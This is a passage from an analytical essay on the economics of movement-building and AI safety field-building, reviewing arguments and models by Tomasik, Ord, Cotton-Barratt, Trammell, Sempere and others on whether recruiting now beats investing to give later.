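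Tomasik thought even a logistic curve was too optimistic, because most past movements have shrunk or died. Some faded because they won, as the abolitionists did, and others because they lost people's attention, like Occupy Wall Street. On this view, starting early only brings an earlier peak and an earlier decline. But Tomasik made an exception for causes that might otherwise never catch on. If nobody campaigns about the suffering of wild animals, society may never come to care about it, so early work could determine whether a movement exists at all. Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, made a similar point about the fading returns on aid.

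### The slowdown

Giving What We Can's own numbers allow a rough test. The organization began in 2009 with 23 founding members (Giving What We Can, 2024). It had 5,000 members about eleven years later and 10,000 pledgers by August 2025.

| Period | Members at start and end | Growth a year | New members a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 to January 2013 | 23 to 300 | about 130% | about 90 |
| January 2013 to late 2020 | 300 to 5,000 | about 43% | about 600 |
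| Late 2020 to August 2025 | 5,000 to 10,000 | about 16% | about 1,050 |

The growth rate fell by a factor of eight, even though the group added more people each year than before. These figures count pledges, and the number of active donors has probably grown more slowly. Growth of 16% a year is still three times the market benchmark, but that rate doesn't measure how much of the growth the group's spending caused.

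A reader of Wage's post, Zander Redwood, had predicted something like this. The first members were unusually enthusiastic, and because the groups had started at Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League, they had some of the brightest prospects. Redwood expected the groups to run out of the easiest recruits over the next couple of years. Gaensbauer (2019), in *What caused EA movement growth to slow down?*, dated the whole movement's sharp slowdown to around 2015 or 2016, about when its organizations also began to report that they couldn't find the right staff.

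By 2021 Ryan Carey thought that nobody in the movement still believed the original argument. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey (2021) estimated that the movement grew more than 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020, and had seen similar patterns in AI safety. Carey also thought that returns fall for each recruiter, because people persuade their best friends first, then their other friends, then friends of friends, and recruiting gets harder after university. The people who had done the most good through Carey's influence were a couple of close friends from high school and some people from a local discussion group. Carey's later recruiting had made less difference than Carey's own direct work. Carey's very rough advice was that some students should spend one month of full-time effort on recruiting and others a year.

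Another of Carey's reasons was that recruits don't change their minds when the movement's leaders do. When the leaders decided that other problems mattered more, many members complained that the new message didn't represent them. A commenter called AGB replied that this could be a reason to recruit more. Suppose someone spends a year recruiting for the movement instead of working on one problem, and expects to gain two years of other people's work. Five years later the recruiter has switched to a problem that seems ten times as important, and only a quarter of the recruits have followed. Their six months of work on the new problem are still worth five years on the old one. Carey accepted much of this, but doubted that many recruits would ever follow, and thought that recruiting takes time away from thinking and tends to make the recruiter's own ideas harder to change. Whether people can change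 direction matters a lot for AI safety, because the most useful kind of work could change quickly.

The slowdown ended in 2025. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, found that the number of people using the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes rose by 20–25% that year, after two years of moderate decline, while the centre's like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%. A movement that shrinks and then recovers fits a smooth logistic curve no better than an exponential one, so it is very hard to tell from a few slow years whether a movement is near its ceiling.

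### Deadlines, and which work to do first

Tomasik allowed one large exception to the case against haste, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the first such systems fix society's values in place, efforts to shape those values matter a great deal beforehand and hardly at all afterwards. In that case, the size of the movement when AGI arrives matters, rather than the total over its whole history.

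In Tomasik's series, if AGI arrives in the fifth period, an early start gives the movement 24 people instead of 14, a gain of 71%. If AGI arrives in the seventh period, the movement has 46 people instead of 36, a gain of 28%. From the ninth period on there is no gain, because the movement has reached 50 people either way. An early start is therefore most valuable if AGI arrives while the movement is still growing quickly.

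Tomasik also gave smaller reasons for haste. People lose their idealism with age, so they should discount the good they expect to do later, and money raised this year can earn a year's return. The reason to wait was that Tomasik's estimates of what different kinds of charity achieve had changed by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 or even 100 with further study, and some kinds that seemed good might turn out to be harmful. A few years of learning could easily be worth more than a few years of growth, although trying things out is often the best way to learn.

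In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's whole future, should come first. He started from a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong approach, that AI wasn't the main danger, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

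Several kinds of work are nevertheless worth more when they come early. Changes of direction do more good the sooner they come, and so do lasting improvements in skills or in how an organization runs. Early growth is also worth more, because the people and money it brings in can go to whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought that movement-building could bring growth of more than 10% a year until the most easily reached people had joined, and that an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research with what Ord called serial depth also benefits from an early start, because it has to go through many stages in order and extra people can't do them all at once, though Ord was least certain about this case.

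Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to growth and choosing a direction, with more of the research on specific risks coming later. Research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while growth might be worth ten times as much. Ord also warned against growing as fast as possible, because doing so could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

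The advice depended heavily on how much time was left. Ord relied on a survey in which the experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Turning one hour into a hundred over thirty years takes growth of about 17% a year. In ten years, the same rate turns one hour into fewer than five. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AI would probably transform the world in about a decade. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord still argued for some field-building, because nobody can be confident about the date and such work achieves more if AI takes longer.

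Ord added a qualification to the 2014 paper too, based on an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each person's direct work will have counted for more. Ord thought this effect could be large. It is a reason to do some targeted research early, even if most of the money goes to growth.

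### $10 million now or $20 million later

A year after Ord's paper, Nate Soares put numbers on the value of early money. Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI safety. In MIRI's *Why Now Matters* (2015), he wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years. Money has to grow 14.9% a year to double in five years, so his choice implies that early money was worth a return of at least that much. A donor who invested the $10 million at 5% would have only $12.8 million to give MIRI in 2020, so anyone who agreed with Soares should have given at once.

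Soares gave two reasons, only one of which has to do with growth. He expected large funders to enter the field within about five years, which would make each later dollar less useful. He also thought that early growth would let MIRI influence the field's methods and research agenda while there was still little agreement about them. If MIRI began to expand in 2018 instead of 2015, it might be too late to have that influence.

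Tomasik was not convinced by the first reason on its own. If the big funders are certain to come, a donation now adds only a little to the money that will arrive later. For early money to be worth more, it has to affect how much the later funders give, or increase MIRI's influence over a field that will later be well funded. Tomasik thought both were plausible but wasn't sure they justified the exact trade.

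Soares was right that funding would become easier to find, as Coefficient Giving's later spending on capacity-building shows. But he was writing to raise money for MIRI, so his trade is weak evidence about what a neutral donor would have gained.

Tomasik also objected to treating the figure as a discount rate for all charity. Soares's trade implies that a dollar to MIRI loses roughly 10% of its value each year, after subtracting a 5% market return. Over thirty years, that would make an early dollar about 17 times as valuable as a late one. He didn't believe this of charity in general, because new opportunities appear as old ones fill up, and a donor who misses one underfunded cause can look for another. A donor who cares only about AI safety has fewer alternatives, so the right rate for them is one specific to the field, if they can find out what it is.

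### What one more recruit is worth

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offered a way to calculate the value of a recruit. Its model places everyone on two scales. Awareness is how much they know about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. People who score high on both make up the movement. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy (Cotton-Barratt's term), such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

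As awareness spreads, a movement can go one of several ways. It might attract enough people to do all the useful work and stop needing more, or become something that nearly everyone accepts. In both cases its final size is fixed, and recruiting only brings it forward:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 people, gains ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Recruiting ten extra people puts it a day ahead. The benefit is one extra day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to join, or about 250 years of one person's work, which is about 25 years for each of the ten extra recruits.

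This is the same calculation as Tomasik's. In his series, the eventual size is 50, the current size is 1 and the time gained is one period, which gives the 49 extra units of work. Tomasik found the gain small compared with the movement's whole output, whereas Cotton-Barratt found it large compared with the effort of recruiting one person. Cotton-Barratt's comparison is more useful to a donor deciding where to spend the next dollar.

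The result depends almost entirely on how large the movement will become. If it stops at 20,000 people, each recruit is worth about 2.5 years of work, less than most recruits would do themselves if they stayed. If it reaches ten million, each is worth about 2,500 years. Nobody can observe how large a young movement will eventually be, so two people who agree on all the facts about it today could still give values for recruiting that differ by a factor of a thousand.

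The model also depends on current members driving the growth. Cotton-Barratt warned that if growth comes from outside, such as from the spread of a new technology, extra members today may have a much smaller long-term effect. This could well be true of AI safety, since many people become interested because of AI itself, not because a member talked to them. The effect of an extra recruit then compounds only at the rate at which members bring in others, however fast the whole field grows. Persuading people who were about to join anyway only uses up the supply of nearly convinced people. Cotton-Barratt suggested discounting such outreach by up to a factor of ten.

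Cotton-Barratt estimated that a new member of the effective altruism movement was worth about $300,000 of direct work. The estimate averaged over possible eventual sizes of the movement, from 50,000 to 50 million people, and most of the value comes from the high end. With the middle forecast of a million people, the same calculation gives roughly $90,000, and the low forecast gives about $7,000. Cotton-Barratt said that the inputs were "basically pulled out of my head" but would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

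The forecasts were for the long run and could still come true, but growth since then has been disappointing. If the movement had gained ten people a day, the rate Cotton-Barratt assumed for 2015, it would have added nearly 40,000 members by the end of 2025. Li and colleagues counted about 10,000 people actively involved in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes that year. The gap is large, although their count leaves out anyone who had no contact with the centre.

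Cotton-Barratt thought the most likely future for effective altruism was one in which almost everybody knows about it and many people don't support it. In that case, growing too fast in the wrong way can reduce its eventual size. Suppose a movement of 10,000 is gaining ten people a day and heading for a million. A controversial campaign would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The 300 recruits bring the movement forward by only a month, which is worth about 81,000 years of work, while the lost 1% means 10,000 fewer people every year once it reaches full size. Twenty years after that point, the campaign has lost more than twice as much work as it gained, even though at the movement's current size it looked like a gain of 300 people for a loss of 100.

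The loss doesn't exceed the gain until about eight years after the movement stops growing, so the controversial campaign would be the better choice if the deadline came before then. In AI safety, this gives people who expect transformative AI soon a reason to accept controversy in return for quick growth. If it arrives later than they expect, the field will still face the opponents they made.

Small differences in reputation can have large effects on a movement's eventual size, because its supporters come from the far end of the distribution of opinion. In a population of a billion, about 72,000 people are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore advised the movement to avoid hostility and needless controversy, and to win over good communicators early. The history of cryonics seems to fit this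 advice, though the evidence is thin.

The advice also includes direct work. Cotton-Barratt thought poverty relief could put more of its money into growth because it already had well-tested programmes to point to. Work on existential risk had few credible projects in 2015, which limited the attention it received. Research showing that progress was possible might therefore be the best way to build the field, even if other research would reduce the risk more in the short term. Ord had made much the same exception for early research that wins academic credibility.

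In a foreword added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt said that the article had left out an important drawback of growth. Larger movements spend more of their effort on communication and coordination, and extra work on one problem brings diminishing returns, so doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value. This reduces the most optimistic estimates the most. If a movement ten times as large gets only three times as much done, the value of a recruit falls from 25 years to about five and a half in a movement heading for 100,000 people, and from 2,500 years to about 70 in one heading for ten million. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem. Cotton-Barratt now thought that the ideal community might include as many as possible of the people best placed to help and few others, which for some problems could mean staying quite small.

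## Whether recruiting is a form of investing: the debate and models of 2020 and 2021

Before 2020, most writers on the timing of donations compared giving now with giving in about ten years. That year Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford, argued that donors should consider investing for longer than a human lifetime, because $1,000 that earns 5% a year becomes about $131,000 in a century and $17 million in two. But he also counted some kinds of recruiting as investment, and much of the debate that followed was about which kinds.

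### The case for investing to give later

As Trammell told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) on the podcast of the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, future donors will have more knowledge as well as more money. A donor two hundred years ago couldn't have known that bed nets prevent malaria. It would also be a coincidence if the present were the time when money can do the most good.

Patient donors can do well because most people want to use their money within their own lifetimes. Trammell gave the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as outright ownership. Someone who buys a plot and leases it out for a century therefore pays a net price of only about a tenth of its value to own it after the lease ends.

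An institution that waits for centuries can lose its money or its purpose. After a quick look at foundations and religious orders of the past thousand years, Trammell very tentatively put the combined loss at 0.5% a year, which would leave most of a 5% return. *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concluded that donors who value present and future welfare equally should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

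Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, considered starting a long-term fund on this basis. In *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020) estimated that a donor would do about 1% more good by waiting one year, but more than ten times as much by waiting ten years. The estimate allowed for investment returns, theft, changes of purpose and better knowledge.

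Growth of 1% a year comes to only 10% in a decade. The rest of the ten-year figure comes from uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a donor's impact is equally likely to shrink by 30% every year or to grow by 32% every year. The average gain is 1% after one year but eightfold after ten, nearly all of it from the chance of growing at 32% for the whole decade. Hoeijmakers asked readers to take the estimates with "a huge grain of salt", and that caution is warranted here. The same reasoning also strengthens the case for field-building, because its rate of return is even less certain than the market's.

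Hoeijmakers left out what Founders Pledge called investment-like giving, such as persuading other people to invest for charity. Founders Pledge's report *Investing to give* also left it out of its main example, in which a donor called Mary has $1 million and can put it in index funds for ten years. These estimates compare investing with ordinary donations, so they don't show whether field-building beats the market.

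### Trammell's condition

Trammell agreed that fundraising and some movement-building are investments, since they turn this year's resources into more resources next year. But he said this holds only if the recruits are willing to give or to invest, whichever is better at the time. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a donor might spend everything on recruits who are passionate about the cause, "but then they just do it all next year".

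Suppose a donor spends $1 million and wins over people who have $3 million to give. If they give it away at once, the cause gets $3 million of work. If they first invest it at 5% for ten years, the cause gets $4.9 million. Giving at once is a mistake only if the money would be about as useful ten years later. Trammell accepted that if AI will transform society within a decade, there is a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend now. If it will take longer, he thought the answer was unclear. His condition is so much stricter for a donor planning for the next century than for one who expects the decisive years for AI safety soon.

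Trammell had two other doubts about the returns to recruiting. First, recruiting takes people and money away from other uses, whereas buying shares helps create something new, such as a factory. A donor should therefore subtract whatever good the recruits would have done otherwise. If a recruit's $100,000 would have gone to a charity that the donor considers 40% as good as the one it goes to now, the donor has gained the equivalent of only $60,000. Second, the people most open to recruitment probably already planned to do something similar. He suspected that these effects lead people to overestimate the returns, but he hadn't looked at detailed numbers.

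Trammell was also wary of calling research an investment. He thought it behaves like one only if it makes all later work better by some percentage, and even then the improvement has to be worth more than a year's interest. A project that takes twenty years and guides a decision a hundred years away can start in year eighty, with far more money behind it. He admitted he hadn't made this comparison for his own research.

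### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Many people who read or heard Trammell's argument decided to save their money instead of giving it. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *“Patient vs urgent longtermism” has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, thought this was the wrong conclusion. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and "patient" longtermists doubt that the most important decisions will come soon. Longtermist donations looked like spending to the individual donor, but most of the money paid for research, careers, books and community-building. Because people hoped this work would later bring in more money, people and influence, the donations were an investment for the community as a whole.

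Cotton-Barratt believed that longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" over the previous twenty years in the resources it had gathered. Cotton-Barratt also guessed that money invested in financial markets since 2020 would make up only a small proportion of longtermism's influence in 2070.

Cotton-Barratt gave no figures for the claim about the past, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Longtermism began with almost nothing, so any later total looks like very fast growth. It is also one of the worldviews that succeeded, so judging by it alone repeats the selection problem in the histories of other fields. Some of its largest donors made their fortunes from rising share prices, so stock market gains account for part of its lead over the market. The claim is also about an average, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that a donor has to ask whether the best remaining opportunities are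 good investments.

Weak competition was also a reason to expect such opportunities to exist. In financial markets, many investors compete for the same profits, so none can expect to do much better than the rest without unusual skill or risk. Far fewer people are trying to spread any particular worldview, and people with other beliefs won't fund that work just because the returns are high. An excellent recruiting opportunity can therefore go unfunded for years. High returns could last for this reason, but it doesn't follow that any given programme has them.

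Cotton-Barratt was more sympathetic to saving for people who expected critical decisions within a few decades. They might need cash quickly for a great opportunity, whereas patient donors can tie up resources for longer. Projects such as better voting systems might return ten times the money after 20 years and a hundred times after 40, or about 12% a year. In either case, Cotton-Barratt favoured giving a little more at the time, but didn't want the community to give away all its capital in a year, because the best opportunities would run out.

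Benjamin Todd had said that patient longtermists might spend 0.5% of their capital a year, compared with 4% for others. He clarified in a comment that these figures covered only direct work, and that patient donors would probably spend more on recruiting. Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone could separate direct work from investment. If Alice pays for a PhD with her savings, that looks like an investment in her career, but a scholarship for the same PhD looks like a grant. Cotton-Barratt preferred to give each project two scores, one for its value as an investment in the community and one for its progress on the problem itself, and Todd agreed.

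On this approach, some training programmes score low as investments. People who move into a neglected field without understanding why it matters may do useful work there, but not recruit others or change direction when priorities change. Direct work can also score highly as an investment. Todd's example was the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though he thought most direct work brings in fewer people than explicit recruiting.

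### Do the gains fade?

Paul Christiano had made the main argument against treating high returns as a reason to hurry. Like MacAskill's objection, it concerned gifts to poor households. The high returns on these gifts fade to the economy's growth rate as the benefits spread.

On this view, a donor who waits a year still gets the same years of high returns, only later, and loses a year of ordinary economic growth at the end. Meanwhile, the money earns a year's market return, which Christiano conservatively took to be 1 or 2 percentage points higher than economic growth. So the donor comes out slightly ahead by waiting, unless the opportunity is getting worse faster than that.

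For any kind of spending to keep outgrowing the economy, it has to meet this condition:

return × share of the gains put back into the same kind of spending > growth rate of the economy

A programme that returns 20% a year but has only a tenth of its gains reinvested compounds at 2%, slower than an economy growing at 3%. If half the gains are reinvested, it compounds at 10%. Investors in shares take care to reinvest what they earn, and Christiano thought the gains from supporting a growing community of effective altruists might be reinvested too.

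In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagined poor households putting a $10 billion gift into a global index fund that earns 7% a year. In that case, the returns wouldn't fade, but the households would own the money, so the donor still couldn't count on it for later projects.

Commenting on Cotton-Barratt's post, Max Daniel asked whether Christiano's argument also applies to longtermism. A movement can grow faster than the economy only for a limited time, because its share of the world's resources can't exceed 100%. Spending on recruiting now might therefore only bring forward a fixed period of fast growth. Daniel answered that the argument fails if the people and money gained stay committed to the same aims. When recruiting is no longer worthwhile, they can put what they have into shares or whatever else is best, so the growth of those resources doesn't fall to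 the economy's rate.

The table shows both cases for a $1 million opportunity that triples in value over ten years. In "spread out", the gains then grow with the economy at 3%. In "same aims", the people who hold the gains invest them at 5%. A donor who waits keeps the money in shares earning 5% for ten years before taking the opportunity. All figures are in millions of today's dollars.

| | Year 10 | Year 30 |
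|---|---|---|
| Give now, gains spread out | 3.00 | 5.42 |
| Wait ten years, gains spread out | 1.63 | 6.57 |
| Give now, gains keep the same aims | 3.00 | 7.96 |
| Wait ten years, gains keep the same aims | 1.63 | 7.96 |

If the gains spread out, waiting is better by about a fifth in year 30. If they stay with the same aims, the two choices are equal. Daniel's rebuttal therefore removes the advantage of waiting without creating one for giving early. The figures for year 10 suggest a different case for giving early, since a donor who needs the resources by then has nearly twice as much after giving at once as after waiting.

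Daniel pointed out that the start date could also change how large a movement eventually becomes. If longtermists could reach 10% of the world's population by starting now but only 5% by starting in fifty years, they should start now. Starting early could also make the movement smaller in the end, for example if a rushed start put people off.

Bergal replied that longtermists mostly want to influence the world's direction, so their share of the world's resources matters more than the absolute amount they hold. Bergal would gladly have accepted lower financial returns for a larger share sooner. A movement that controlled everything would largely have achieved its aim already, so its later investment returns would hardly matter.

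Daniel thought few kinds of spending fully met the requirement to keep the same aims. Adding AI safety researchers wouldn't meet it if most of them couldn't or wouldn't switch to a cause that turned out to matter more, such as climate change. Research results wouldn't meet it either, unless they brought in money or people who could work on anything. Recruits also wouldn't meet it if they lost interest faster than the donor would, or insisted on spending now when it would be better to invest.

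This test is hard to pass for somebody who wants to do as much good as possible in any area. It is easier for a donor who cares only about AI safety, because they don't need a researcher to be willing to work on climate change. That donor still needs researchers who can move from one approach to another as AI changes. Financial investments must pass a similar test, since a fund's trustees can change their minds or lose the money.

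Bergal thought that people were more flexible than money in the short run. A recruit can earn money to donate or work on the problem directly, while the movement was having trouble turning its money into direct work. But this flexibility doesn't show whether recruits bring in others, or pass on their values for long enough to compete with investing in shares. Bergal guessed that they do, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree.

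### People whom money can't reach later

Earlier in 2020, Bergal had suggested another reason to recruit early: spending money later may not win over the same people. People are more open to a new idea when others around them already hold it. Bergal knew of no good way to use money to turn today's leading politicians into longtermists, but if longtermism became a large movement, younger people or the children of longtermists could one day hold those positions.

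Bergal put this into a deliberately simple model, in which a movement aims to have as many longtermists as possible in some critical year. Some people are members and others are reachable, meaning they would join if someone made the effort. Each year, the number of reachable people grows in proportion to the number of members. The movement receives a fixed income, which it can invest or spend on recruiting reachable people at a constant cost per person. It can't recruit more people than are reachable, however much money it has.

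In a hypothetical example, a movement has 100 members, every ten members make one more person reachable each year, and recruiting each person costs $10,000. A donor with $3.1 million, invested at 5%, can recruit people as soon as they become reachable. Membership then grows by 10% a year and reaches 673 after twenty years. If the donor instead waits twenty years, the fund grows to about $8.2 million, enough to recruit more than 800 people. But only 200 people have become reachable, because membership has stayed at 100. Recruiting them all brings membership to 300 and leaves $6.2 million with no one else to recruit.

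Even the donor who recruits steadily keeps most of the money invested at first, because there are only ten people to recruit in the first year, at a total cost of $100,000. Bergal similarly found that a large part of the money often belongs in investments, and didn't claim that the next dollar should always go to recruiting. The model shows only that holding off on recruiting entirely can waste an opportunity.

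Michael Dickens, who had also been writing about when to give, found a mistake in Bergal's code. In a year of investing, the program added the new balance, with interest, to the old balance instead of replacing it, so savings more than doubled every year. In the model, the movement also had to either spend or invest its whole income each year. Dickens pointed out that if it could split the money, it would do best to spend a fixed proportion every year, and that switching between the two only approximated this. Bergal accepted both corrections and adopted the revised model. The central point still held, because it depends on the shortage of reachable people rather than on the exact return on savings.

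The model can't show how people become reachable. If news about AI makes people willing to work on its safety, they will become reachable whether or not the field recruits early, and a donor who waits will find plenty of them. If they need to know someone in the field first, money saved for later is a poor substitute for having members now. Both probably happen, and the value of early recruiting depends on how many people become reachable each way.

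### A model with capital and people

Nuño Sempere, whose mentor on the project was Trammell, built a more complete model of the same choice. It has two stocks, capital and people. The movement can invest its capital or spend it on direct work or recruiting. Its members can do direct work, recruit, or take ordinary jobs and donate. With the numbers from the 2020 drafts, the stocks change each year as follows:

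change in capital = 6% of capital + members' donations − direct spending − recruiting spending

change in people = new recruits − 5% of people

new recruits = b × (√(recruiting money × number of recruiters))^0.44

b measures how easy recruiting is and rises by 1% a year, while wages and donations rise by 3%. The aim is to maximize the value of direct work over all future time, discounted by 0.5% a year for the risk that something ends it.

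The exponent of 0.44 matters most. It means that doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only 36% more people. Sempere had to keep the exponent below 1 to avoid impossible results. In the example, a team of five with a budget of $20,000 recruits about five people a year. Each recruiter also gives up a $2,000 donation by not having an ordinary job, so a recruit costs about $6,000 in all. A new member who will donate $2,000 a year, rising with wages, is worth more than that:

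$2,000 ÷ (6% − 3% + 5%) = $25,000

The calculation divides the yearly donation by the interest rate minus wage growth plus attrition. If each recruit always cost $6,000 and was worth $25,000, the movement should spend everything on recruiting, get back more than four times as much, and repeat. It would soon include everybody, and Sempere wrote that the best plan quickly "takes over the world". The exponent prevents this by making each additional recruit cost more, so the movement should stop recruiting when the next one would cost $25,000.

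For the same reason, the best amount to spend on recruiting depends on what a recruit costs, what a recruit will contribute and what capital earns, not on how many members the movement already has.

Over the long run, both stocks settle into steady growth. For the number of people to grow at a constant rate g, the number of new recruits has to grow at that rate as well. Recruiters increase at g, and recruiting money increases at g plus the 3% growth in wages, so their combined effect grows at g plus 1.5%. The exponent reduces this to 44%, and easier recruiting adds 1%:

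g = 1% + 0.44 × (g + 1.5%)

The solution is 2.96% a year. Recruiting spending therefore grows at 2.96% plus 3%, or 5.96% a year, just below the 6% that capital earns.

The 2.96% is the rate at which the movement grows once it has recruited as much as is worthwhile, not the return on recruiting. At that point, the next dollar spent on recruiting earns the same 6% as a dollar of capital. The movement would give up value if it stopped recruiting because its membership was growing more slowly than its investments.

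These results depend heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.45 instead of 0.44, the number of people would grow at 3.05% a year and recruiting spending at 6.05%, faster than the capital that has to pay for it. The model would then have no best plan, as with any exponent above about 0.444. Nobody had measured the exponent that precisely, so the model can't be used as evidence that recruiting's returns fall in just the right way.

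The other numbers also fit real movements badly. Sempere's simulation starts with $10 billion and 100,000 people. With an exponent of 0.44, a thousand recruiting teams bring in only about 21 times as many people as one team. Under the model's formula for the best amount of recruiting, the movement would spend about $70,000 in the first year and gain about 13 recruits, while 5,000 members leave. Sempere called the draft a work in progress and said its estimates needed improvement. The model is more useful for working out which facts matter than for deciding how much to spend.

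One of its stranger results is that, in almost all cases, the share of members doing direct work rather than recruiting eventually falls towards zero. Sempere likened this to a Ponzi scheme. The number of direct workers still rises, but the number of recruiters rises faster. How soon this matters depends on how quickly extra direct work loses value. The share halves about every 84 years under one assumption, and about every 3,500 years under another that looks just as reasonable.

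Wiblin had raised a similar worry with Trammell, saying that groups that put nearly everything into promoting themselves have almost always been scams. Trammell replied that a movement would eventually become rich enough to make direct spending the better choice, because growing its capital by another 7% would add very little to what it could achieve. He also agreed that it should do some direct work along the way to learn. Sempere's result shows that a plan can be optimal in theory and still leave most of a movement's work for the very distant future. The model leaves out the effect of this delay on recruits, who might reasonably want to see some results before they join.

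### A movement that stops growing

In the 2021 version, Sempere and Trammell changed how money and people combine in recruiting. With this change, the number of people in a patient movement now approached a constant in the long run. A movement is patient if it discounts the future slowly enough compared with the return on its capital and the growth of wages.

The movement stops growing because it loses a percentage of its members each year, while recruiting has severe diminishing returns. Suppose that 5% of members leave every year, a fifth of members recruit, and the number of people they bring in each year is 20 times the square root of the number of recruiters. A movement of 32,000 has 6,400 recruiters, who bring in 1,600 people a year, exactly as many as leave. If the movement doubled to 64,000, it would lose 3,200 people a year and recruit only about 2,260, so it would shrink. Extra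 capital makes no difference, because the movement is short of people who can recruit.

Money can keep a movement growing if it can replace recruiters, for instance by paying for advertising that works as well as a friend's advice. In the 2020 version, money could do this to some extent, and recruiting also became easier every year, so growth never stopped. Sempere accepted that the constant size came from the assumptions, and that case studies of real movements could overturn that result. Giving What We Can added more people each year even as its growth rate fell, so its record can't be used to decide between the versions.

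Even if the number of people stays constant, spending on both recruiting and direct work keeps growing exponentially. Spending grows faster on the activity where money can more easily replace people, so almost all the money eventually goes there. If money can replace people well in direct work but poorly in recruiting, the movement ends up spending nearly everything on direct work.

In 2020, Trammell had argued that the balance between a movement's money and its people would simply fluctuate, so people who took well-paid jobs to donate were as useful as ever. In the model, however, capital keeps building up while people remain scarce. This led Sempere and Trammell to think it plausible that donating had become less valuable compared with direct work, and would continue to do so. For a rich funder, this is a reason to spend capital on finding people, as long as the spending works.

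One of several objections from readers was that the model allows for people leaving but treats capital as permanent, even though donors can also lose interest and take their money with them. The reply was that this simply lowers the return on capital. If shares earn 6% but 2% of the movement's money leaves each year, its capital effectively earns 4%. That makes spending soon more attractive, and a movement that loses money quickly enough no longer counts as patient.

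The model also leaves out recruiting very rich people. The same reader thought that effective altruists had found it easier to attract money than workers. This strengthens the conclusion about donations, because a movement that can recruit a billionaire has even less need for its ordinary members to earn money for it. One such recruit can also be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones, which makes an average return on recruiting hard to interpret.

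Another reader offered a simpler explanation for why the movement had more money than it could easily use. Share and cryptocurrency prices had risen for years, and a few donors had become extremely rich. That could have happened whether recruiting was easy or hard.

The most important objection for field-building was that people in the model join only when someone spends money or working time to recruit them. Many real members find a movement through something they read online, or because they see its work and like it. A young movement can grow quickly in this way for some time. The formula for the value of a recruit shows how much difference this makes. If every 25 members bring in one extra person a year at no cost, that is free growth of 4% a year, and a recruit's value doubles:

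$2,000 ÷ (6% − 3% + 5% − 4%) = $50,000

If existing members bring in new people at a rate of 6% a year, the value is $100,000. At 8%, or one extra person a year for every twelve or thirteen members, the value has no limit until possible recruits begin to run out. A donor would need to know this rate quite accurately to choose between funding recruitment and buying shares, and should count only people who would not have joined without the existing members.

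## Measuring what programmes return: surveys and cost models from 2020 on

Since 2020, funders and programmes have collected some evidence on how many people join AI safety because someone spent money recruiting or training them. Coefficient Giving asked people in the field what had brought them there. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, calculated how much research various programmes would produce. Several programmes have counted how many of their graduates now work in the field. These studies come closer to measuring an actual rate of return than the theoretical models of 2020 and 2021, but they contain little data on whom the recruits go on to recruit.

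### What people say brought them in

Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys each covered a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. In one open-ended question, Coefficient Giving asked them for the four most important influences on their careers.

Bergal gives the 2023 answers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Of 329 respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, came next with 11%. Only six people named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when it was new.

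Bergal warns that the figures may be skewed. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do field-building. People who know a funder is asking may also think first of things it has funded.

The surveys also missed everyone who encountered a programme but never entered the field. Suppose university groups reached 4,000 students, and 82 of them entered the field (the number who named a group in 2023). If 60 out of 4,000 similar students entered without meeting a group, the groups made the difference for only 22 people, but if none did, they made the difference for all 82. The survey result would be the same in both cases.

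Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. Nanda told Bergal about a summer programme at 17 or 18, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. The summer programme, the Cambridge group and 80,000 Hours could each fairly report Nanda as a success, but the field gained one researcher.

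The surveys are decent evidence that deliberate efforts often affect careers, but they don't measure what another dollar would achieve. Thirty-seven people named Yudkowsky's writing, but a grant can't reliably produce another writer with that much influence, and Bergal says that most people who write about AI risk should expect few readers. In Bergal's experience, programmes and events are safer to fund because they can change careers without being exceptionally good.

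### The Center for AI Safety's models

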